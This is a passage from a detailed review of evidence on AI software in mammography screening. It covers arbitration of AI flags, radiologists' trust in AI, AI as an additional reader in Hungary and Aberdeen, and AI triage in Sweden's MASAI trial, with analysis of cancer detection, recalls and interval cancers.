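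The arbiters also made new decisions on the human arm's cases, so any effect of working on old cases, with no patient waiting, applied to both arms. There may well have been such an effect, because the real programme had recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers, but the study's arbiters recalled only about 326 of them in the human arm. Whether some women with cancer are recalled evidently depends on who arbitrates, which is another reason to doubt simulations that treat an old decision as fixed.

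### What arbitration did to the early detections

The next table shows, for each type of cancer, the share of women with that cancer who were flagged by at least one reader and the share who were recalled in the end.

| Type of cancer | Women | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | One human and AI: flagged | One human and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
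| Interval | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, AI seemed to offer much earlier detection. The percentages imply that one human and AI flagged 124 women with interval or next-round cancers, while two humans flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 of these women were still flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, reducing the difference from 73 women to ten. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

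Arbiters dismissed three-quarters of these women in the AI arm and more than half in the human arm, so the losses were not unique to AI.

The software by itself flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, about 105 women. The pathway recalled about a quarter of these women. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the shares recalled after a flag were 24% for interval cancers and 21% for next-round cancers. The software and centres differed, so the close match may be partly chance. Still, the London arbiters rejected about the same share of these flags as a rule that dismissed most of them automatically.

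### The 93 cancers that arbiters overruled

In the AI arm, arbiters dismissed 93 women with cancer whom the software had flagged. Of these, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. Based on the percentages in the table, arbiters also dismissed about 24 women with cancer whom only the human reader had flagged.

Experts who had not taken part in the arbitration had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. Warren and colleagues compared those sites with the software's boxes:

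| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

The software correctly flagged the 36 women in the last row but drew its box in the wrong place. An arbiter who looked at the box and saw normal tissue had no good reason to recall the woman.

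For interval and next-round cancers, the experts marked where the cancer later appeared, whether or not the earlier mammogram showed it. A box in the right place therefore does not prove that any sign of the cancer was visible on that mammogram.

Boxes in the wrong place may have made the correct ones less convincing. The mammograms of the 93 women had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without.

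Earlier images, which the software does not use, probably also played a part. Of the 93 women, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because human readers flag far more women at a first screening, when there is no earlier mammogram, and this lowers the share of all arbitrated cases with earlier images.

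The arbiters' own answers show a smaller difference. They reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cancers with such images, compared with 60% of all cases with earlier images in the AI arm. (The paper's discussion section gives 71% instead of 66%.)

### Did the arbiters distrust AI, or see no reason to recall?

Xi and Golden (2026), who both work at Google, write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that arbiters overruled correct decisions by the software. They call for research on building trust and on making the software's results easier to explain. They do not mention that the software had marked only the wrong place in 36 of the women.

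Some evidence suggests that arbiters had limited trust in the software. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbiters said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five answers. Only one trusted it very much, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images were available. Arbiters were also dissatisfied with the software's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancers, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. This difference adds little evidence, because people who have just overruled an opinion will usually be dissatisfied with it.

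The arbiters had good reason to be cautious. The software flagged 3,124 of the arbitrated women who did not have cancer, and the arbiters correctly dismissed 2,307 of those flags. They also dismissed flags for 93 women who did have cancer, so about one in 26 of the 2,400 dismissed flags was correct. Recalling all 2,400 women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and about 25 of them would have been healthy for every one with cancer. Among the women the arbiters did recall in the AI arm, the ratio was about four to one.

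The same counts suggest that the arbiters could not tell the software's early detections from its false alarms. They recalled 26% of the healthy women it had flagged (817 of 3,124), and the pathway recalled about 24% of the flagged women who had interval or next-round cancers. If the images had contained signs that a trained reader could use, the recall rate should have been clearly higher for the women with cancer. If the arbiters could not tell the two groups apart, trusting the software more would have led them to recall more women from both, in roughly the same proportions as before.

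A lack of usable evidence therefore explains most of the 93 cases better than distrust does. Distrust remains plausible for the 24 women in whom the software had marked the cancer and nothing else. But the study does not report how many healthy women had a single box that the arbiters dismissed, so these cases do not show that a more trusting arbiter would have done better. The arbiters could also always see whether a case came from the AI arm, so the study cannot separate their reaction to the software from their reaction to the image.

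### What Stockholm's arbiters did with real patients

In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm trial in which two radiologists and AI read every mammogram, the arbiters' decisions did affect patients. The researchers later analysed recalls by who had flagged the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives their results for 5,480 women who went to arbitration, somewhat fewer women than in the trial's main report. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

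| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Arbiters were three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist flagged her mammogram as when only AI did, yet the women recalled because of AI were about six times as likely to have cancer. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and AI did not, the arbiters recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. The researchers conclude that arbiters relied less on AI than on a colleague, and that this may reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

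The figures are stronger evidence that arbiters recalled too many of the women flagged by a radiologist than that they recalled too few of those flagged by the AI. The 22% cancer rate among women flagged by the AI covers only those the arbiters recalled, who were presumably the clearest cases. The women they did not recall could have had a far lower rate.

If the arbiters had recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by AI, and all the extra recalls had been false alarms, about 7% of the recalled women would still have had cancer, twice the share among women flagged by one radiologist. The actual yield of extra recalls depends on how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer, which the trial's follow-up should show.

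The researchers offer a second explanation, that the signs AI detects may be less obvious to a radiologist. This would fit the London results. Stockholm's arbiters could see the software's score for each mammogram, yet they recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only AI had flagged. Showing arbiters a score, as Warren and colleagues suggest for London, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

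German radiologists accepted a different kind of AI flag much more often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software with a "safety net", which alerts radiologists when they judge a mammogram normal but the software has classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

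Much of the contrast is probably because the German safety net flagged only 1.5% of mammograms, while the Stockholm software flagged 5.7%. An alert also only prompts a radiologist to reconsider a mammogram, which is a smaller step than a decision to recall. The German study does not show how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected were for cancers.

In the German data, arbiters were also ready to act on human suspicion. Readers sent 8,032 mammograms to arbitration although AI had classed them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, so about 1% of the recalled women had cancer. A programme that gave more weight to the AI's "normal" classification could avoid many of these recalls, but it would miss some of the 20 cancers at that screening.

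### When readers do not know that it was AI

Hiding whether a mark came from AI or a radiologist is one way to separate distrust of AI from disagreement about the image. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used this method with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists served as second readers and saw the areas that a first reader had marked. The first reader, chosen at random, was either AI or one of five other radiologists. All the marks looked alike, and the second reader knew their source in only half of the cases. The second reader made the final decision, without arbitration.

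Second readers corrected AI errors more often when they knew the marks came from AI (19.1% of readings) than when they did not (13.6%). But they rejected AI's correct marks about equally often, dismissing a marked cancer seven times when they knew the source and six times when they did not. They never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had correctly marked.

Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the six dismissals made when the source was hidden. They suggest that the cancers AI marked were less convincing, and most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. However, the numbers are very small, and the readers may sometimes have guessed the source, because 304 of the 420 areas that AI marked were harmless.

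Sossavi and colleagues also calculated that, after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI did the first reading as when a radiologist did. They interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinized AI more closely. The AI's errors may instead have been easier to spot. Of the harmless findings that AI had marked, second readers cleared 63% of the large calcifications but only 21% of the masses.

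This scrutiny did not make up for the extra false alarms. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of readings when AI went first and in 85.0% when a radiologist did. The readers did not have earlier mammograms, which would probably have helped them dismiss more false alarms. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the software.

### Can readers rely on AI too much?

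Readers can also give up a correct suspicion because AI does not flag the same finding. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists judged 758 examinations with and without AI support. Half of the examinations were from women with cancer.

| | Examinations flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 59% | 84% | 67% |
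| Radiologists with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 96% |

With AI support, the radiologists' results moved closer to the software's. They correctly cleared 69 more healthy women but also cleared 23 more women with cancer. Deference to the AI may not fully explain this change, because the test itself had made the radiologists unusually suspicious. In ordinary screening, the original radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same examinations. AI may therefore have brought the radiologists in the test partly back to their normal habits, and the effect could be weaker in a real programme.

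Outside mammography, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own observations. Assuming independence can make agreement between a radiologist and AI look more reassuring than it is, because both may miss a tumour for the same reason.

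Warren and colleagues suggest several ways to help arbiters judge AI flags: software that compares current and earlier images, fewer unnecessary boxes, a label for the type of abnormality, and feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. Without that feedback, arbiters may learn to trust AI flags too little. They can find out within weeks that they recalled a healthy woman because of AI, but if they dismiss a correct flag, the cancer may not be found for up to three years, and they may never hear of it.

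## Can AI find cancers that both human readers passed?

Programmes can use AI as an extra reader to catch some of the cancers that both human readers miss. Two people read every mammogram as usual and send disagreements to arbitration, while the software separately reads the same images. If the outcome is no recall but the software has flagged the mammogram, one or more experienced readers look at it again, with the suspicious areas marked, and decide whether to recall the woman.

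Because both humans still read every mammogram, this design should not miss cancers that they would have found, whereas replacing a reader can. It does add reviews and recalls. Women whom arbitration decided not to recall can also get another review, so some of the cancers this design finds are ones that a human reader had already flagged.

### The rollout in Hungary

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes early prospective evidence from MaMMa Klinika, a Hungarian screening provider with four sites, which introduced software called Mia in three phases. In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed the software's flags from one site. The extended pilot covered all four sites, and three radiologists each reviewed every flag before one of them decided. In July 2022 the provider made this review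 part of normal care, and a single radiologist reviewed each flag.

| Phase | Mammograms | Flagged for extra review | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Extra cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot, 2021 | 3,746 | 396 (10.6%) | 6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Extended pilot, 2021 | 9,112 | 1,024 (11.2%) | 22 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Live use, July 2022 to January 2023 | 15,953 | 1,186 (7.4%) | 48 | 11 | 0.7 |

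The extended pilot includes the first pilot's mammograms, so the total is 24 extra cancers and 70 extra recalls among about 25,000 mammograms. That is roughly three extra recalls per 1,000, in a programme that already recalled about 70 to 77 per 1,000. Of the 18 extra cancers whose type is known, 15 were invasive. Eight of the 17 with a known size measured 10 mm or less.

The gain halved between the extended pilot and live use. Before the launch, the provider had moved to a stricter setting to reduce the number of reviews, but this can explain only a small part of the fall. In a simulation, an even stricter setting would still have found 11 of the extended pilot's 13 extra cancers. Having one radiologist instead of three review each flagged case may have mattered more, and with so few cancers, chance could account for much of the difference.

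The extra recalls were also less accurate in live use, where 11 of 48 recalled women had cancer, than in the extended pilot, where 13 of 22 did. During the pilots, the provider called women back after telling them their result was normal, so the radiologists may have recalled only the clearest cases.

Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which developed Mia. Follow-up lasted two to nine months, too short to count the interval cancers that both the AI and the readers missed.

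### The GEMINI study in Aberdeen

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version of Mia in the NHS screening service in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. Some of the researchers again had ties to the company, but the university and the NHS analysed the data in a workspace that it could not enter.

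The study covers 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended. An IT error kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the software. This probably did not distort the results, because the human readers' cancer detection rate was almost the same with and without the error. Another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those the software received, were of a kind it could not read. Women with such examinations would get no extra check in a real programme either, so the benefit across all screened women would be somewhat smaller than the study's figures.

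The human readers did not see the AI's result until they had made the routine decision. If they had decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it together. These senior readers were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer.

AI flagged 1,345 mammograms (12.4%) that routine screening had not recalled. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the cancer detection rate by 10.4%, or 1.0 per 1,000. With only 11 cases, the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

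Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. This service arbitrates cases on which the two readers disagree, so one reader had presumably flagged each of the four. That leaves seven cancers that both readers had passed, or about 0.6 per 1,000 women.

The researchers had the software's output for every mammogram, so they could also simulate 17 workflows chosen in advance, including the one they tested live. Two used AI only as an additional reader, five used it only to reduce the number of human readings, and ten did both. The table shows four of the 17.

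| Workflow | Cancers found, compared with routine screening | Recalls, compared with routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| AI additional reader, as tested live | +10.4% | +11.3% |
| AI additional reader, stricter operating point (simulated) | +9.4% | +9.3% |
| No second human reader if the first reader and AI both pass the mammogram (simulated) | no change | −12.2% |
| The first and third workflows combined (partly simulated) | +10.4% | −0.8% |

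The study's main workflow, the combined one, would have added 55 recalls through the extra review and avoided about 59 by skipping the second reader when the first reader and AI agreed that a mammogram was normal. None of the avoided recalls had led to a cancer diagnosis. The workflow would also have reduced human readings by up to 31%. However, first readers might judge differently if a colleague no longer checked most of their negative decisions.

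### How many flags must people review to find one more cancer?

In Aberdeen, AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for 11 cancers, or about 122 flags per cancer. At the stricter operating point, it would have flagged 896 mammograms, leading to 45 recalls and the detection of 10 of the 11 cancers, or about 90 flags per cancer.

The averages understate how many more flags and recalls the looser setting needs to find each extra cancer. Moving from the stricter to the looser setting added 449 flags and ten recalls to find one more cancer. The same kind of comparison from live use in Hungary gives 729 more flags and 24 more recalls for one more cancer. A programme with enough readers may still choose the looser setting, but it should base that decision on these figures rather than on the average of 122.

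Two other prospective studies allow the same calculation. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for mammograms that only AI flagged in Stockholm. For *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women at six German sites, where the AI's flags went to the same arbitration meeting as the radiologists'.

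| Study | Flagged by AI but not through routine reading | Recalled | Extra cancers | Flags per extra cancer | Flags per extra cancer, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, first pilot | 396 | 6 (1.5%) | 6 | 66 | 18 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 79 | 25 |
| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 108 | 46 |
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 99 | not reported |
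| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 86 | not reported |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 122 | 90 |

These figures are too uncertain to rank the programmes. Chance alone could put the true figure for Aberdeen between about 70 and 245. All the figures are higher than in ordinary arbitration, where third readers in Coventry found one cancer per 44 cases and the Dublin meetings found one per 24. But without AI, someone would have to reread far more cases, roughly 800 concordant negatives for each clearly visible cancer in Norway.

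The number of extra cancers AI finds depends on the human readers as well as the software, so a low yield can mean that the readers missed few cancers. Suppose two readers miss 40 cancers, and AI flags 1,000 of the mammograms they passed, including 20 of the 40. If arbiters recall ten of those 20 women and the clinic confirms all ten cancers, the yield is one extra cancer per 100 flags. If the readers had missed only 20 cancers, the same software would produce almost as many flags but only five extra cancers, or about one per 200.

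The number of cancers in the population matters for the same reason. In Stockholm, AI alone flagged 3.4% of mammograms, compared with 12.4% in Aberdeen, yet the number of flags per cancer was similar. Stockholm screens women from the age of 40, and its radiologists found fewer than half as many cancers per 1,000 women as Aberdeen's did, so there were probably fewer missed cancers for AI to find.

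Arbiters who recall more of the women flagged only by AI should find more cancers, but the German results suggest that the gain is limited. The German meetings recalled 17% of these women, about four times the share in Stockholm or Aberdeen, but found a similar number of cancers per woman flagged. They made about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with five in Aberdeen. Differences in the software and the women screened may explain part of this, but the results also fit the evidence from London that arbiters struggle to tell the AI's early detections from its false alarms.

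Better software could reduce the number of flags. The Aberdeen team had no time for the recalibration that the company recommended, so it used operating points based on older local data, and AI flagged more mammograms than it had in that data. Mia also did not compare new mammograms with earlier ones. For 54% of the women they did not recall (about 690), the senior readers dismissed the flag because the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones. Without those flags, there would have been about 59 per cancer instead of 122. But slow-growing cancers can also look unchanged, so follow-up may show that a few of these dismissals were mistakes.

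The reviews are quick. The Aberdeen readers decided 63% of the cases within 30 seconds. At half a minute each, the 122 reviews for each extra cancer take about an hour, or two to three hours of staff time with two or three readers present. The five recalls probably take more time, if each requires an hour of a radiologist's time, as the Norwegian researchers assume.

### What kinds of cancer does AI add?

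Seven of the 11 Aberdeen cancers were invasive, six of them intermediate grade and one of the highest grade. The other four were DCIS, three of them high-grade. None of the 11 was low-grade, so as a group they do not look harmless. However, DCIS made up a larger share of these cancers (four of 11) than of those found by routine screening (23 of 106), although the numbers are small.

The German findings give more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. All nine invasive cancers that only AI had flagged were what Lehnen and colleagues call Luminal-A-like, meaning that they were hormone-sensitive and their cells were dividing slowly. None had spread to the lymph nodes. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors that treatments commonly target. Those misses do no harm when AI is an additional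 reader, but they suggest that AI may add fewer detections of the most dangerous cancers than its overall detection rate implies.

However, four of the nine were lobular cancers, a type also overrepresented among the interval cancers that both readers had passed in Norway. In the German study, the software flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, while radiologists flagged seven on average. It also did better on architectural distortion, where the normal pattern of breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. AI may therefore help most with subtle signs that both readers are likely to miss. The study was too small to settle this, and its researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

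Some cancers that only AI flags are serious. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a 55-year-old woman in the Stockholm trial whom both radiologists had passed. She had in situ disease and a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node.

### Which cancers remain out of reach?

Many interval cancers leave no sign on the earlier mammogram that either people or software can use. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found no visible sign of cancer on 69% of them.

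Moshina and colleagues also ran AI on the 46 interval cancers from Bergen. The software rated 19 of them low risk, and the radiologists saw nothing in 12 of those, even though they knew where the cancer had later appeared. The software marked the right place in 16 of the 46, but the radiologists saw at least a subtle but meaningful sign in only ten of those 16. Moshina and colleagues conclude that AI could help readers find between 11% and 22% of these interval cancers earlier.

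In a larger Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) started with 305 interval cancers, 40% of which had received the highest AI risk score at screening. AI had marked the right place in 78% of the 120 cases they reviewed. They calculate that AI could in theory prevent about 30% of interval cancers if every correctly marked cancer led to a recall and a diagnosis. But AI had marked a cancer that was clearly visible or showed meaningful signs to the radiologists in only 25 of the cases. That is about 8% of the 305, and even this figure is probably too high because of hindsight.

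Looking at the same mammogram again is unlikely to persuade anyone about the other correctly marked cancers, but a different test might find some of them. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation from 2020 in which women with a high AI score after a negative double reading would go straight to further imaging, such as MRI. The software identified many women who later had interval or next-round cancers. The simulation could not show how many of those cancers an MRI would have revealed at the time, or how many healthy women would have needed a scan.

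AI has more room to help with cancers found at the next screening round, which made up about two-thirds of the clearly visible misses in the Norwegian estimate. Finding them one round earlier brings diagnosis forward by two years in Norway or Hungary and three in Britain, although many of the visible ones grow slowly.

### Would finding them earlier improve outcomes?

Fewer interval cancers would be the first sign of a benefit, but GEMINI is too small to show a reduction. In the NHS records that Google's researchers used, about 2.9 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which would mean about 32 in a group the size of GEMINI's. If a third of the 11 extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers, as the Norwegian estimate suggests, the number would fall by about four. Chance could easily cause a change of that size. The service will follow the women for three years, but all of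 them had the AI check, so there is no comparison group.

A randomised trial could provide that group, but on the same assumptions it would need well over 300,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would take even longer to find out whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

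## Can a second human read only some of the mammograms?

An AI additional reader leaves both human readings in place, so it doesn't help a programme that is short of radiologists. Two other designs use a second human reader for only some mammograms. Under AI triage, the software scores each mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one or two people read it. Under the supporting-reader rule, one person reads each mammogram first, and a second person reads it only if the software's assessment differs from the first reader's.

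| AI score | First reader | Human readings under AI triage | Human readings under the supporting-reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Passes the mammogram | One | One |
| Low | Flags it | One | Two |
| High | Passes the mammogram | Two | Two |
| High | Flags it | Two | One |

If both designs use the same operating point, they differ only in how they handle the mammograms that the first reader flags. Under triage, nobody else reads a flagged mammogram with a low score unless it goes to arbitration. Under the supporting-reader rule, a second person checks a flagged mammogram if its score is low, but the software's agreement counts as confirmation if its score is high.

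Triage also differs from the supporting-reader rule in that the AI scores each mammogram before anyone reads it. Readers can therefore tell that a mammogram on the single-reading list scored low, even if nobody shows them the score. Under the supporting-reader rule, the first reader can judge the image before any AI result appears.

### How MASAI divided the work

The strongest evidence on AI triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The women and radiographers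 did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's decision, as is usual in the region. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram in the same unblinded way, without AI.

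The radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had to read the images without the marks before switching them on. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any radiologist, including one reading alone, could send a difficult case to arbitration by two radiologists.

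The table shows what happened to the 39,996 women in the AI group whom the 2023 report covers.

| AI risk score | Women | Human readers | AI marks | Recalled | Screen-detected cancers | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | 30,464 (76%) | One | No | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | 6,351 (16%) | One | Yes | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 (high) | 2,875 (7%) | Two | Yes | 416 | 208 | 72 |
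| No score | 306 (1%) | Two | No | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Two people read 7% of the mammograms because of their scores, and these contained 85% of the cancers found. The highest-scoring 1% of mammograms alone contained 136 of the 244 cancers. These shares probably overstate somewhat how well the software identifies cancers, because the radiologists knew the scores and had instructions to recall most of the women with the highest scores. The table also omits any low-scoring cancer that the single reader missed.

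The manufacturer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but in Malmö, where the trial's mammograms were read, 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. A programme that adopts the same rule may therefore double-read more or fewer mammograms than it planned.

### How many more cancers did the AI group find?

The 2023 report was a safety check, planned for after 80,000 women had been screened, in case single reading missed too many cancers. To pass, the AI group needed a cancer detection rate above 3 per 1,000. This threshold was low, since ordinary double reading in the region found about 5. The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, 20% higher than the control group's 5.1, with a confidence interval from no difference to 50% higher.

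Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, gave the results for the whole trial.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
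| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The AI group found 29% more cancers than the control group (confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. The AI group recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. But among women aged 60 and over, false alarms were more common in the AI group.

The gain in cancers detected grew from 20% to 29% because of the women who joined last. Subtracting the 2023 counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers among about 13,000 women in the AI group and 59 among nearly as many in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trusted it more. In groups this small, the increase could also be due to chance.

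### What kinds of cancer were they?

| Screen-detected cancers | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| – low-grade DCIS | 3 | 3 |
| – intermediate-grade DCIS | 29 | 20 |
| – high-grade DCIS | 32 | 20 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – lowest grade | 100 | 67 |
| – intermediate grade | 128 | 118 |
| – highest grade | 35 | 29 |
| – larger than 20 mm | 44 | 48 |
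| – spread to lymph nodes | 60 | 55 |
| – lobular | 31 | 40 |
| – triple-negative | 16 | 6 |

Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group did not find more low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, and conclude that AI helps to find cancers that matter. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, the only grade that clearly increased. Some of these may have been overdiagnosed.

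Screening found ten more triple-negative cancers in the AI group. These cancers are dangerous and often appear between screenings, so finding them early is valuable, though the numbers are small. Screening found fewer lobular cancers in the AI group, but chance could explain this Swedish result, and the software in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues detected lobular cancers well.

### Did AI triage reduce interval cancers?

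The main purpose of MASAI was to compare interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the result after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
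| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial began, the researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more, given how much reading the design would save. The upper end of the interval is just below that limit, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

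MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The two groups differed by 11 cancers, and a difference at least that large would occur about four times in ten if the underlying risk were the same in both (p = 0.41). A trial would need well over half a million women in each group, more than ten times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 12%.

Many reports nonetheless presented the 12% reduction as an achievement. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* linked AI to fewer dangerous cancers between screenings. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, wrote that AI "facilitated" the reduction, but also quoted the researchers' statement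 that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) and fewer of the types with a poorer outlook than slow-growing luminal A (43 against 59). These differences all favour the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results. The comparisons also overlap, because one large, aggressive tumour counts in all three.

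### Why sensitivity rose more clearly

Unlike the difference in interval cancers, the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Counting screen-detected and interval cancers, the figures work out as follows:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise sensitivity, so the rise alone does not prove that women benefited.

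The two kinds of cancer together total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have produced groups with nearly the same number of cancers. Some of the 65 additional diagnoses may be due to chance. Others are presumably cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, and the rest would be overdiagnosis. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group, but MASAI covered only one round.

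The gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, Hall reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Sensitivity did not rise for in situ cancers, probably because few of them cause symptoms between screenings, so it is high with either method.

### How far the Swedish result carries

The trial used one version of one company's software on one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single breast unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Sweden recalls few women and begins screening at 40. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years of practice could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that less experienced readers might raise more false alarms. The researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

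Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial, and the manufacturer does not appear among the funders. The principal investigator, Kristina Lång, read some of the mammograms and was the only participating radiologist who knew the interim results before recruitment ended.

MASAI tested several changes at once. Triage only removes a human reading, so it cannot explain why radiologists found more cancers in the AI group. The increase presumably came from the marks, the visible scores and the instruction to recall most of the highest-scoring women. The researchers intended the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting fewer false alarms when cancer was unlikely and fewer missed cancers when it was likely. A programme that used the scores only to divide up the work should not expect to find 29% more cancers.

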